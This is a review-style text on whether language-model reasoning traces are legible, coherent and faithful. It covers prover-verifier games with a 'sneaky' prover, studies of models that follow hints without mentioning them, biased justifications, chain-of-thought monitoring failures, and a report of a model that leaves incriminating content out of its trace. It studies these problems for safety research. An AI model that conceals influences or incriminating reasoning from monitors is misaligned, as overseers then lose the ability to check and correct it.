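### Training a model to write checkable solutions

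Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to train for legibility directly. They adapted the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A prover writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. In the helpful role, the prover is trained to write correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the "sneaky" role, it is trained to write solutions with wrong answers that the verifier still rates highly.

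The aim is a prover and verifier with two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind can produce.

The deceptive role is needed for soundness because a verifier trained only on honest attempts may learn to accept anything that looks like a worked solution. Early in training, one highly rated solution to a problem about lemonade sales discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated about the seller's relatives.

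In each round of training, the verifier first learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier through reinforcement learning. A single language model plays both roles, and the prompt sets which one. Both models restart from their original state in the next round, so only the verifier's training data changes.

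The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's solutions to the same problem. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the prover's role (a right answer for the helpful prover, a wrong one for the sneaky prover) and −V′ for one that doesn't.

The table shows the rewards for four solutions with invented verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5.

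| V′ | Answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Right | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −1.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the third solution has the right answer but gets a lower reward than the second. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule to put convincing the verifier ahead of getting the right answer. An alternative rule that put the right answer first worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles under the alternative rule, so the verifier could learn to recognise a style instead of checking the solution.

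They also prove a result about an idealised version of the game, in which provers can be any function from problems to solutions and the verifier commits to its strategy first. A pair that is complete and sound corresponds exactly to an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy. For example, if the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it. Real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the experiments can only test for approximate versions of the two properties.

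### What happened to legibility and accuracy?

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and about 100,000 more problems generated by ChatGPT. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, its writing became largely unintelligible, though it still reached right answers.

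The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with a limit of 45 seconds for each. The judges assessed the whole solution, not just its final answer, and were never told whether their judgements were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four people who performed no better than chance. They also left out about a third of the problems in each round because the model's attempts were all correct or all incorrect.

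People became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only on answers. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking is most useful. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct much more often.

Training in the game led to lower accuracy than training on answers alone could achieve, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the game-trained prover and 80% for the one trained only on answers.

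Training also depended on the verifier's size, and worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

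The sneaky prover's solutions also show that a well-structured solution can contain an error. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. A solution from a late round adds the areas correctly but then gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, so the flatmates would need four gallons and pay $100 each. The correct answer is 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. As with claim 7 of the worked example, every number has a clear source, but one calculation is wrong.

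GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions support this. The average rating rose over successive rounds while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low, so the flaws seem to have become more concentrated. People also found the later solutions harder to judge, but this comes from a pilot study with ten people. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy.

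The game rewards right or wrong answers and the verifier's approval, but not coherence. The helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent as a result of that training, so training a model to convince a weak checker can keep its solutions readable and well ordered. The experiment can't show how much of the human judges' improvement came from better support between steps, because the wording, length and layout of the solutions also changed.

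### Separating the solver from the writer

In this game, a single prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using two models instead, one to solve the problem and another to turn the first model's working into a legible explanation. Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game.

A solver is first trained only on right answers and then left unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working in one of two roles. In the faithful role, it aims to write a convincing solution with the same final answer as the solver, and in the sneaky role, a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer, so it doesn't need to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

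"Faithful" here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's, even if their arguments are completely different. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness.

The approach also changes the meaning of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be right every time, while Kim and Lee require the verifier to accept the solution only when the answer is right. A system can therefore be checkable even if it sometimes gives wrong answers. Suppose the solver gives the wrong answer, −8.5, for the worked example. A faithful translator must keep that answer, so it can't write a sound solution, and a good verifier should reject whatever it writes.

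The practical reward is normally positive when the faithful translator's translation scores above average with the verifier. If the solver is wrong, the reward for such a translation is negative, to discourage persuasive errors.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They tested the models on 1,024 arithmetic problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K.

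| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system avoided almost all of the loss of accuracy. This is largely due to the design, since a translator that copies the solver's answers must be nearly as accurate as the solver. The more important question is whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check.

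Evidence on whether coherent reasoning is easier to check is limited. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee also observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test human readers.

The comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit of separating the two tasks, because the solver could work through a problem before the translator wrote the final version, while the ordinary prover had no chance to do this. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could have been another main cause of the ordinary prover's low score.

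### Can a weaker model use the trace?

Roytburg and colleagues examined legibility across existing models instead of training a new one. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on three datasets: 5,000 problems from MATH, 448 science questions from GPQA, and 1,585 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

Their measure, transfer utility, is based on how well a weaker model can continue a partial trace. They calculate it as follows:

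1. Choose problems that all the reasoning models answered correctly, and split each trace into sentences.
2. Give a weak model the problem and the first three sentences, then the first six, and so on up to the whole trace.
3. Let the weak model continue from each point for up to 1,024 tokens, and record whether it reaches the right answer.
4. Group the results by how much of the trace the weak model saw, in bands of 2%, and average its accuracy over all the bands.

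The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Neither had special training to write reasoning traces.

Suppose there were only five bands, and a weak model failed with the first 20% and 40% of a trace but succeeded with 60%, 80% and 100%. The trace would score 3/5, or 0.6. A trace that helped only when the weak model had seen all of it would score 0.2. Roytburg and colleagues call this average "first-order transfer utility". A second-order version measures how evenly the first successes are spread across the bands, so models whose traces usually become useful at the same point get a low score.

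A trace can have high transfer utility without being coherent. For example, a trace that states the answer in its first sentence, with no support, would score very well. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores after excluding prefixes that already contained the right answer. The models' new ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original one, so early answers don't explain most of the differences between models.

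Length is a bigger concern, because models with longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68). Half of a 5,000-token trace may contain several times as much reasoning as a full 700-token one. Adjusting for length changed the ranking somewhat, but the adjusted ranking still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original.

### Are the most accurate models the least legible?

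Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility. They conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer, but the full ranking is less clear.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
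| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 9 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 10 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks second to last for transfer. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth for accuracy, rank first and third for transfer. Magistral-Small has the lowest transfer score and middling accuracy.

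These results don't establish that more accurate models are generally less legible. The ranks in this table have a correlation of only about −0.17, and the correlation becomes about +0.27 without the two GPT-OSS models, which come from the same developer. The published interval for the correlation, −0.42 to −0.36, is also too narrow to reflect the uncertainty of generalising from 12 models.

A very accurate model can still produce reasoning that is of little use to a weaker model. On MATH, the weak models succeeded with about 60% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's partial traces on average, compared with 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The difference may be due more to how developers trained the models to control length than to the models' ability. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 rank tenth and eleventh for brevity, while GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth.

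### Does transfer utility predict successful checking?

Finding a mistake in a solution is a different task from continuing one, so Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether complete traces from 11 of the models were correct. Some of the faulty traces came from problems that most of the reasoning models had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the others by inserting an error into a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong answer.

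The table shows the correlation between a reasoning model's transfer utility and Phi-3-Mini's F1 score for detecting faulty traces.

| Dataset | Type of error | Correlation | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Inserted | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| MATH | Natural | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| LSAT | Inserted | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| LSAT | Natural | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | Inserted | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| GPQA | Natural | −0.71 | −0.44 |

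Transfer utility was a good predictor in mathematics, a less reliable one on logic questions, and not a useful one in science. Only the adjusted correlation for mathematics is statistically significant at the 5% level.

In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural errors but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. On the LSAT questions with inserted errors, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms when traces had higher transfer utility, but it didn't catch more errors. Most of the benefit in the experiment by Rubin-Toles and colleagues also came from fewer false alarms.

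All three checkers were close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, with accuracy between 51% and 57% when sound and faulty traces had equal weight. This makes sense if coherence depends on what the reader already knows. A step may follow immediately from a fact about chemistry, but a weak checker that lacks that fact can't verify the step, however clearly the trace states it.

The pattern also varied between checkers. OLMo-3-7B gave similar results to Phi-3-Mini for inserted errors in mathematics, but the correlation for natural errors was only 0.14. For Llama-3.2-1B, higher transfer utility correlated with worse detection of inserted errors (−0.61). That model did worse than chance on the task, so it may have been too weak to use a clearer trace.

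The inserted errors weren't always subtle either. Roytburg and colleagues meant to keep each altered trace within 15% of its original length, but only about 68% of the altered mathematics traces were. They also caution that a correlation doesn't show that raising transfer utility would make checking easier.

Existing reward models don't seem to reward this kind of legibility. On problems that all 12 models solved, scores from two general reward models and a process reward model had almost no correlation with transfer utility. There is therefore little reason to expect that training a model to raise these scores would make its traces more useful to weaker models.

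### Are unreadable traces incoherent?

Whether people can read a trace doesn't determine whether it is coherent. The worked example is still easy to read without claim 2, so an AI judge that looks for meaningless text, as Jose's did, would probably find nothing wrong.

Conversely, someone could correct the eight-claim solution and shorten it to "−3/2; −9/(p−2); 8; (q+5)/11; −21.5; −13.5". Most readers would find this baffling, but a person who knew the problem could recognise the slopes and solutions and see that they are in the right order. The notes are hard to read but not badly disordered, because most of what is needed to derive each later number comes before it.

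Repetition can also make reasoning less legible without making it less coherent. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only on right answers, it began by solving each problem several times. Each solution could have been sound, but a reader with 45 seconds would struggle to check them all.

Some unreadable traces, however, are clearly incoherent. One prover paired with the smallest verifier was asked for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya. The correct answer is 45. The prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "some useful concepts" but never did. It then gave 3 × 5 as 190, started counting dollars, and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". Nothing in the question or the earlier steps explains the dollars, so even a better reader couldn't make sense of the argument.

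Some traces reach the right answer in language that no reader can interpret. The definition of coherent factuality applies to a list of claims, so a judge has to identify the claims before deciding whether they support one another. A judge who can't identify them can call the trace illegible but can't tell whether it is coherent. A right answer doesn't show whether it is, because the trace may contain a sound argument in an unfamiliar form or no argument at all.

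If a translator like the one built by Kim and Lee rewrites a hard-to-read reasoning trace in plain language, it might recover the original argument or invent a new one that reaches the same answer. A reader could check the rewritten version but would learn little about the coherence of the original.

Outsiders can't attempt this assessment for many commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may be clear and well ordered even if the full trace is unclear and disordered.

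## Does coherent reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A coherent trace shows one way to get from the question to the answer, but the model may have reached the answer in another way. Faithfulness is the extent to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A reader can judge coherence from the text, because it concerns how the sentences relate to one another, to the question and to background knowledge. Judging faithfulness requires comparing the trace with the model's computation, which the text doesn't reveal.

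Many researchers nevertheless treat traces as explanations of what a model did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

### One property without the other

Suppose a model has memorised −13.5 as the answer to the problem about points on a line. It could still write a corrected version of the eight-claim solution, with every claim supported. The trace would be coherent and true, but it wouldn't explain how the model reached its answer if the model would have given −13.5 whatever it wrote.

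A faithful trace can also be incoherent or false. A model that writes "I can't solve this, so I'll guess −13.5" may be describing exactly what it did, but gives the reader no reason to believe the number. If a model did use the wrong value in claim 7 to get −8.5, claim 7 is false but still shows how the model got that number.

### Plausible arguments for contradictory answers

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model's reasoning justified an answer it already favoured. They asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared.

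In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. It reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and that Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes for the same reason. Instead, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

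A reader who saw only the answer about the river would find nothing wrong with it, because its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The problem appears only when the reader compares it with the answer to the reversed question.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

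- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on that type of question by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
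| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the study reported higher rates, between 3.2% and 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous, which could explain some of the flagged pairs.

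The reversed wording might also lead a model to recall different facts and so reach a different answer. For example, models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts for both questions and changed only its argument. The researchers also found signs of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. They consider this evidence preliminary because it doesn't establish what caused the answers.

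The study also found a type of unfaithfulness that is visible in a single trace. One problem was to find the positive whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But it tried only one pair of values for n = 2, then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. A coherence check could catch this, because the general claim has no support.

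Arcuschin and colleagues call such steps unfaithful partly because the strongest models recognised them as illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation. This suggests that a model could have acknowledged the flaw. But a flaw is easier to notice when reviewing a solution than when working it out, so the result doesn't show that the model knowingly concealed it.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

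Another way to test faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that could influence the answer and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the approach to reasoning models by adding hints to questions, and found that the models often followed a hint without mentioning it in the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this kind of test with three small models and three sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. They recorded a model's normal answer, then added a hint for a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, an LLM judge checked whether the trace mentioned the hint as a reason.

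For every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the traces that followed the hint didn't mention it. When the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer, almost none mentioned it. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels only 80% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the 2023 study as evidence against the simple picture that the question leads to the trace, which leads to the answer. If a hint changes the answer but never appears in the trace, the hint may have influenced the answer directly.

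Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A short text can't report everything that influenced a large computation. They found that hints could affect answers through the trace even when the trace didn't mention them. For example, a hint favouring option C might lead a model to collect facts that support C, and those facts might then lead it to choose C. The trace would leave out why the model selected those facts but still contain reasoning that affected the answer.

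Their other evidence is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. They interpret the increase with k as a sign of incompleteness, but the chance rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 traces did so would be about 89%, even though 87% of individual traces would omit it.

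They also replaced whole traces with three dots to see whether the answer changed. When the trace had omitted the professor hint, this changed 20% to 40% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers. The rate was mostly below 20% for the other models. Some of these traces therefore affected the answer, but most answers stayed the same without them.

### Measuring how much each step matters

The hint test gives one verdict for a whole trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step instead. They define it as the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

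advantage = P(final answer | text so far and this step) − P(final answer | text so far)

Here "final answer" means the answer the model originally gave, whether right or wrong. To estimate each probability, a program stops the trace at that point, has the same model continue it 50 times, and counts how many continuations end with that answer.

Suppose that 20 of 50 continuations from claim 6 of the worked example end with −8.5, compared with 45 of 50 from claim 7. Claim 7 then has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Claim 8 can add at most 0.1, because 0.9 of the continuations from claim 7 already end with that answer.

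Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate. Comparing two neighbouring points reliably detects a change only if it is as large as about 0.28 in the worst case. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting changes, as follows:

1. A program divides the trace into stretches in which the probability of the final answer stays roughly constant.
2. It combines the continuations within each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps, for example, provides 1,250 continuations.
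3. It calls the step between two stretches consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that the change exceeds 0.1, and if it can attribute the change to that single step.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to half of the continuations and tested the selected steps on the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps passed again. The method is less suitable when the probability rises gradually, because it may attribute a change that took several steps to only one of them.

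The wording of a step can mislead readers about its effect on the answer. One trace for a competition geometry problem contains two steps that both look like sensible self-checks. At step 220, the model flagged a possible error in how it had set up the problem and proposed checking again, but this had no effect on the probability of its final answer. At step 305, it flagged a possible error in the coordinates of point A. This step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

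A step with a low advantage can still be necessary to the argument. If the model would almost always work out the slope in claim 2, writing that claim hardly changes the probability of the answer. But deleting it would leave a gap for the reader, and the model might use the expression in later steps.

This also limits what the measure shows about when a model settles on an answer. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that with thinking on, the model effectively solves more problems before the response begins. But each continuation contains reasoning of its own, so a model that will probably succeed may still need to write the steps down to find the answer.

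The measure is more informative when the prompt includes a hint. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, chosen because online readers had clearly judged that they had. Without a hint, the model sided with the poster 37% of the time. When the prompt said that an expert sided with the poster, that figure rose to 95%, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

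In one response, the model weighed the author's intentions against the harm caused, mentioned the expert's opinion, and decided in the author's favor. A test that checks only whether the trace mentions the hint would count this as faithful. But the model was almost certain to reach that verdict from the start, and nothing it wrote measurably changed that.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

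Du and colleagues tested whether language models could find the consequential steps by reading the trace. They used four models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step to assess. The researchers also trained versions of the same models, which they call critics, on traces with measured probabilities.

The main traces came from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, and only about 2% of their steps were consequential. The researchers scored the judges and critics by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when an evaluator ranks the consequential steps above the others. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect evaluator wouldn't score 1, because the labels contain sampling error. The researchers estimated a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, by using half of the continuations to predict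 the labels computed from the other half.

The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from the datasets used to train the critics and 0.080 on a separate dataset. These scores are better than chance but far below the ceiling of about 0.6. The critics scored higher, especially on traces with wrong answers.

| | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | About 0.02 | About 0.02 |
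| Trained critics | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The difference was also clear when the critics selected only the 0.5% of steps they considered most important. In traces with wrong answers, 55% to 72% of the selected steps were consequential, roughly matching the ceiling, compared with only 8% to 29% in traces with right answers.

The critics may have done well on traces with wrong answers partly because these often have an obvious turning point. In many of them, the model committed to the wrong answer only when it stated that answer at the end, and a critic could learn to select such statements.

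The difference in the critics' performance between traces with right and wrong answers also depends on how the researchers define a step's importance. When they measured progress towards the correct answer instead of the model's own answer, the critics' scores were lower overall. But relative to chance, the critics did at least as well on traces with right answers as on those with wrong ones. Under both definitions, the text was a poor guide to which steps mattered. The study didn't test human readers or evaluators with more than 32 billion parameters.

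### When a model has to write the steps down

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in a 2025 reply to the hint studies that models in those studies didn't need the trace to reach the answer, so they could settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. A model can't choose its answer first if the task is too hard to solve without writing steps down. It has to put intermediate results in the text and use them later, so the trace should carry information about the computation.

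METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a similar argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that were hard to guess, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

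The 131 clues ranged from stating the answer outright to posing a puzzle, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR classified a clue as requiring a trace if the model had at most a 1% chance of working it out without one.

METR examined 21,272 traces with clues of this kind and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main reasoning steps nor mentioned the clue. A trace can meet this standard and still misrepresent where the reasoning came from. For example, if the clue is 7 + 8 × 2 and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7, the trace passes because it shows the calculation, even though the model invented the dream. Under a stricter standard that required models to acknowledge the clue, they weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

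METR also tested whether another model could tell from the trace if the solver had used a clue. This model correctly identified 99.3% of the traces where the solver had used one and 96.2% of those where it hadn't. However, METR had used an unusual prompt to make the solvers follow the clues, which may have made them more likely to mention the clues.

The argument is less convincing when an influence needs little reasoning of its own. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records, using cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without a reasoning trace. They then removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

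If p₁ is the model's accuracy with the detail and p₀ its accuracy without it, they estimate that the detail influenced at least this share of the correct responses:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if accuracy is 50% with the detail and 40% without it, the detail influenced at least 20% of correct responses. In the study, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses on average. A record of whether there was a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either detail as a reason for the diagnosis.

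A trace that doesn't mention the patient's sex could still be coherent, since the laboratory results might be enough to support the diagnosis. The model needed the trace to reach the diagnosis, but the patient's sex could affect the diagnosis without appearing in the trace.

Bürger and colleagues also added each missing detail only after the model had settled on a diagnosis. Adding the patient's sex at that point produced 7% of the full effect, and adding the thyroxine query produced 14%. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. This fits Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a hint can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in it.

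The two sets of results are compatible, because METR's models had to work out the clue step by step. Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces become reliable evidence of an influence only when it requires a long enough sequence of computations. They haven't tested this, and their experiments used harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information.

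### What a reader can infer from a coherent trace

A reader can check the argument in a coherent trace without knowing how the model reached its answer. If the algebra in a corrected solution to the points problem is sound, then p + q is −13.5, even if the model memorised the number.

A reader needs evidence from outside the reasoning trace to learn how the model reached its answer. One useful test is whether the model can answer without writing any steps. If it can't, the trace probably contributed to the answer, though it may still leave out other influences. Reversing the question or removing a detail can reveal some of those influences.

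Arcuschin and colleagues consider traces more useful for identifying unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. An unsupported step is a reason to doubt the argument, but a trace without one may still not show a bias that affected the answer. This limitation matters most when the answer depends on judgement. A reader can verify every line of a short algebraic solution, but a diagnosis involves weighing the evidence, and a coherent explanation may not reveal what influenced that weighing.

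## Do coherent explanations help the people who read them?

Coherent explanations can help people check an answer, but they can also persuade people to accept a wrong one. In experiments, readers relied more on a model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was right. They were less likely to accept a wrong answer if the explanation contradicted itself. Displays that break reasoning into steps and show how the steps connect seem to help people find mistakes, though the evidence comes from short arithmetic problems.

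In this section, "explanation" means any reasoning or supporting detail that a reader sees with the answer, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer.

### What should an explanation do for its reader?

A useful explanation leads people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and helps them find the mistake when an answer is wrong. Researchers who know the correct answers can measure these effects directly. Many studies instead ask whether people liked, understood or trusted an explanation, and a wrong explanation can score well on those questions.

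Explanations can lead people to accept more of a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and adding explanations raises the share of answers that people accept from 60% to 80%. If the increase is the same for right and wrong answers, people accept ten more of each. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong answers overreliance.

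### Explanations make right and wrong answers more convincing

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant used responses from a fictional AI system called Theta to answer eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly, so most participants had little knowledge of the answers.

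Half of Theta's answers were right. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over the right and wrong answers.

| What Theta provided | Participants who agreed with a right answer | Participants who agreed with a wrong answer | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
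| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations without sources increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so these ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

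Explanations could still be worth providing if the model is usually right. If 90% of Theta's answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have reached about 72% accuracy with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. But with explanations, they would also have accepted more of the wrong answers.

Sources helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because they provided evidence from outside the explanation. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta's answer was wrong and sources were available, participants who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may have been more likely to open links, which could explain some of this difference.

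### When an explanation contradicts itself

Kim and colleagues also compared wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations with wrong answers that had consistent ones. One of the study's questions was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

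Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. They agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, averaged over responses with and without sources. A contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the extra trust that an explanation usually brings, but participants still agreed with most of the wrong answers.

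An earlier part of the study suggests how a contradiction can help. Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud. In 13 tasks ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, and in nine of these the participant ended up agreeing with it. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked it three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer.

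The comparison between contradictory and consistent explanations was not controlled, however, because the researchers found the contradictions in three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT had written for wrong answers, rather than inserting them. Those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The contradictory explanations also contained facts that pointed to the right answer, so a reader could have used the population figures to work out Brazil's share without treating the contradiction as a warning about Theta.

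None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. It also didn't test missing steps, which may be harder to notice because the reader has to realise that something is absent.

### Longer explanations increase confidence

Adding text to an explanation can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), in experiments with 301 participants. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

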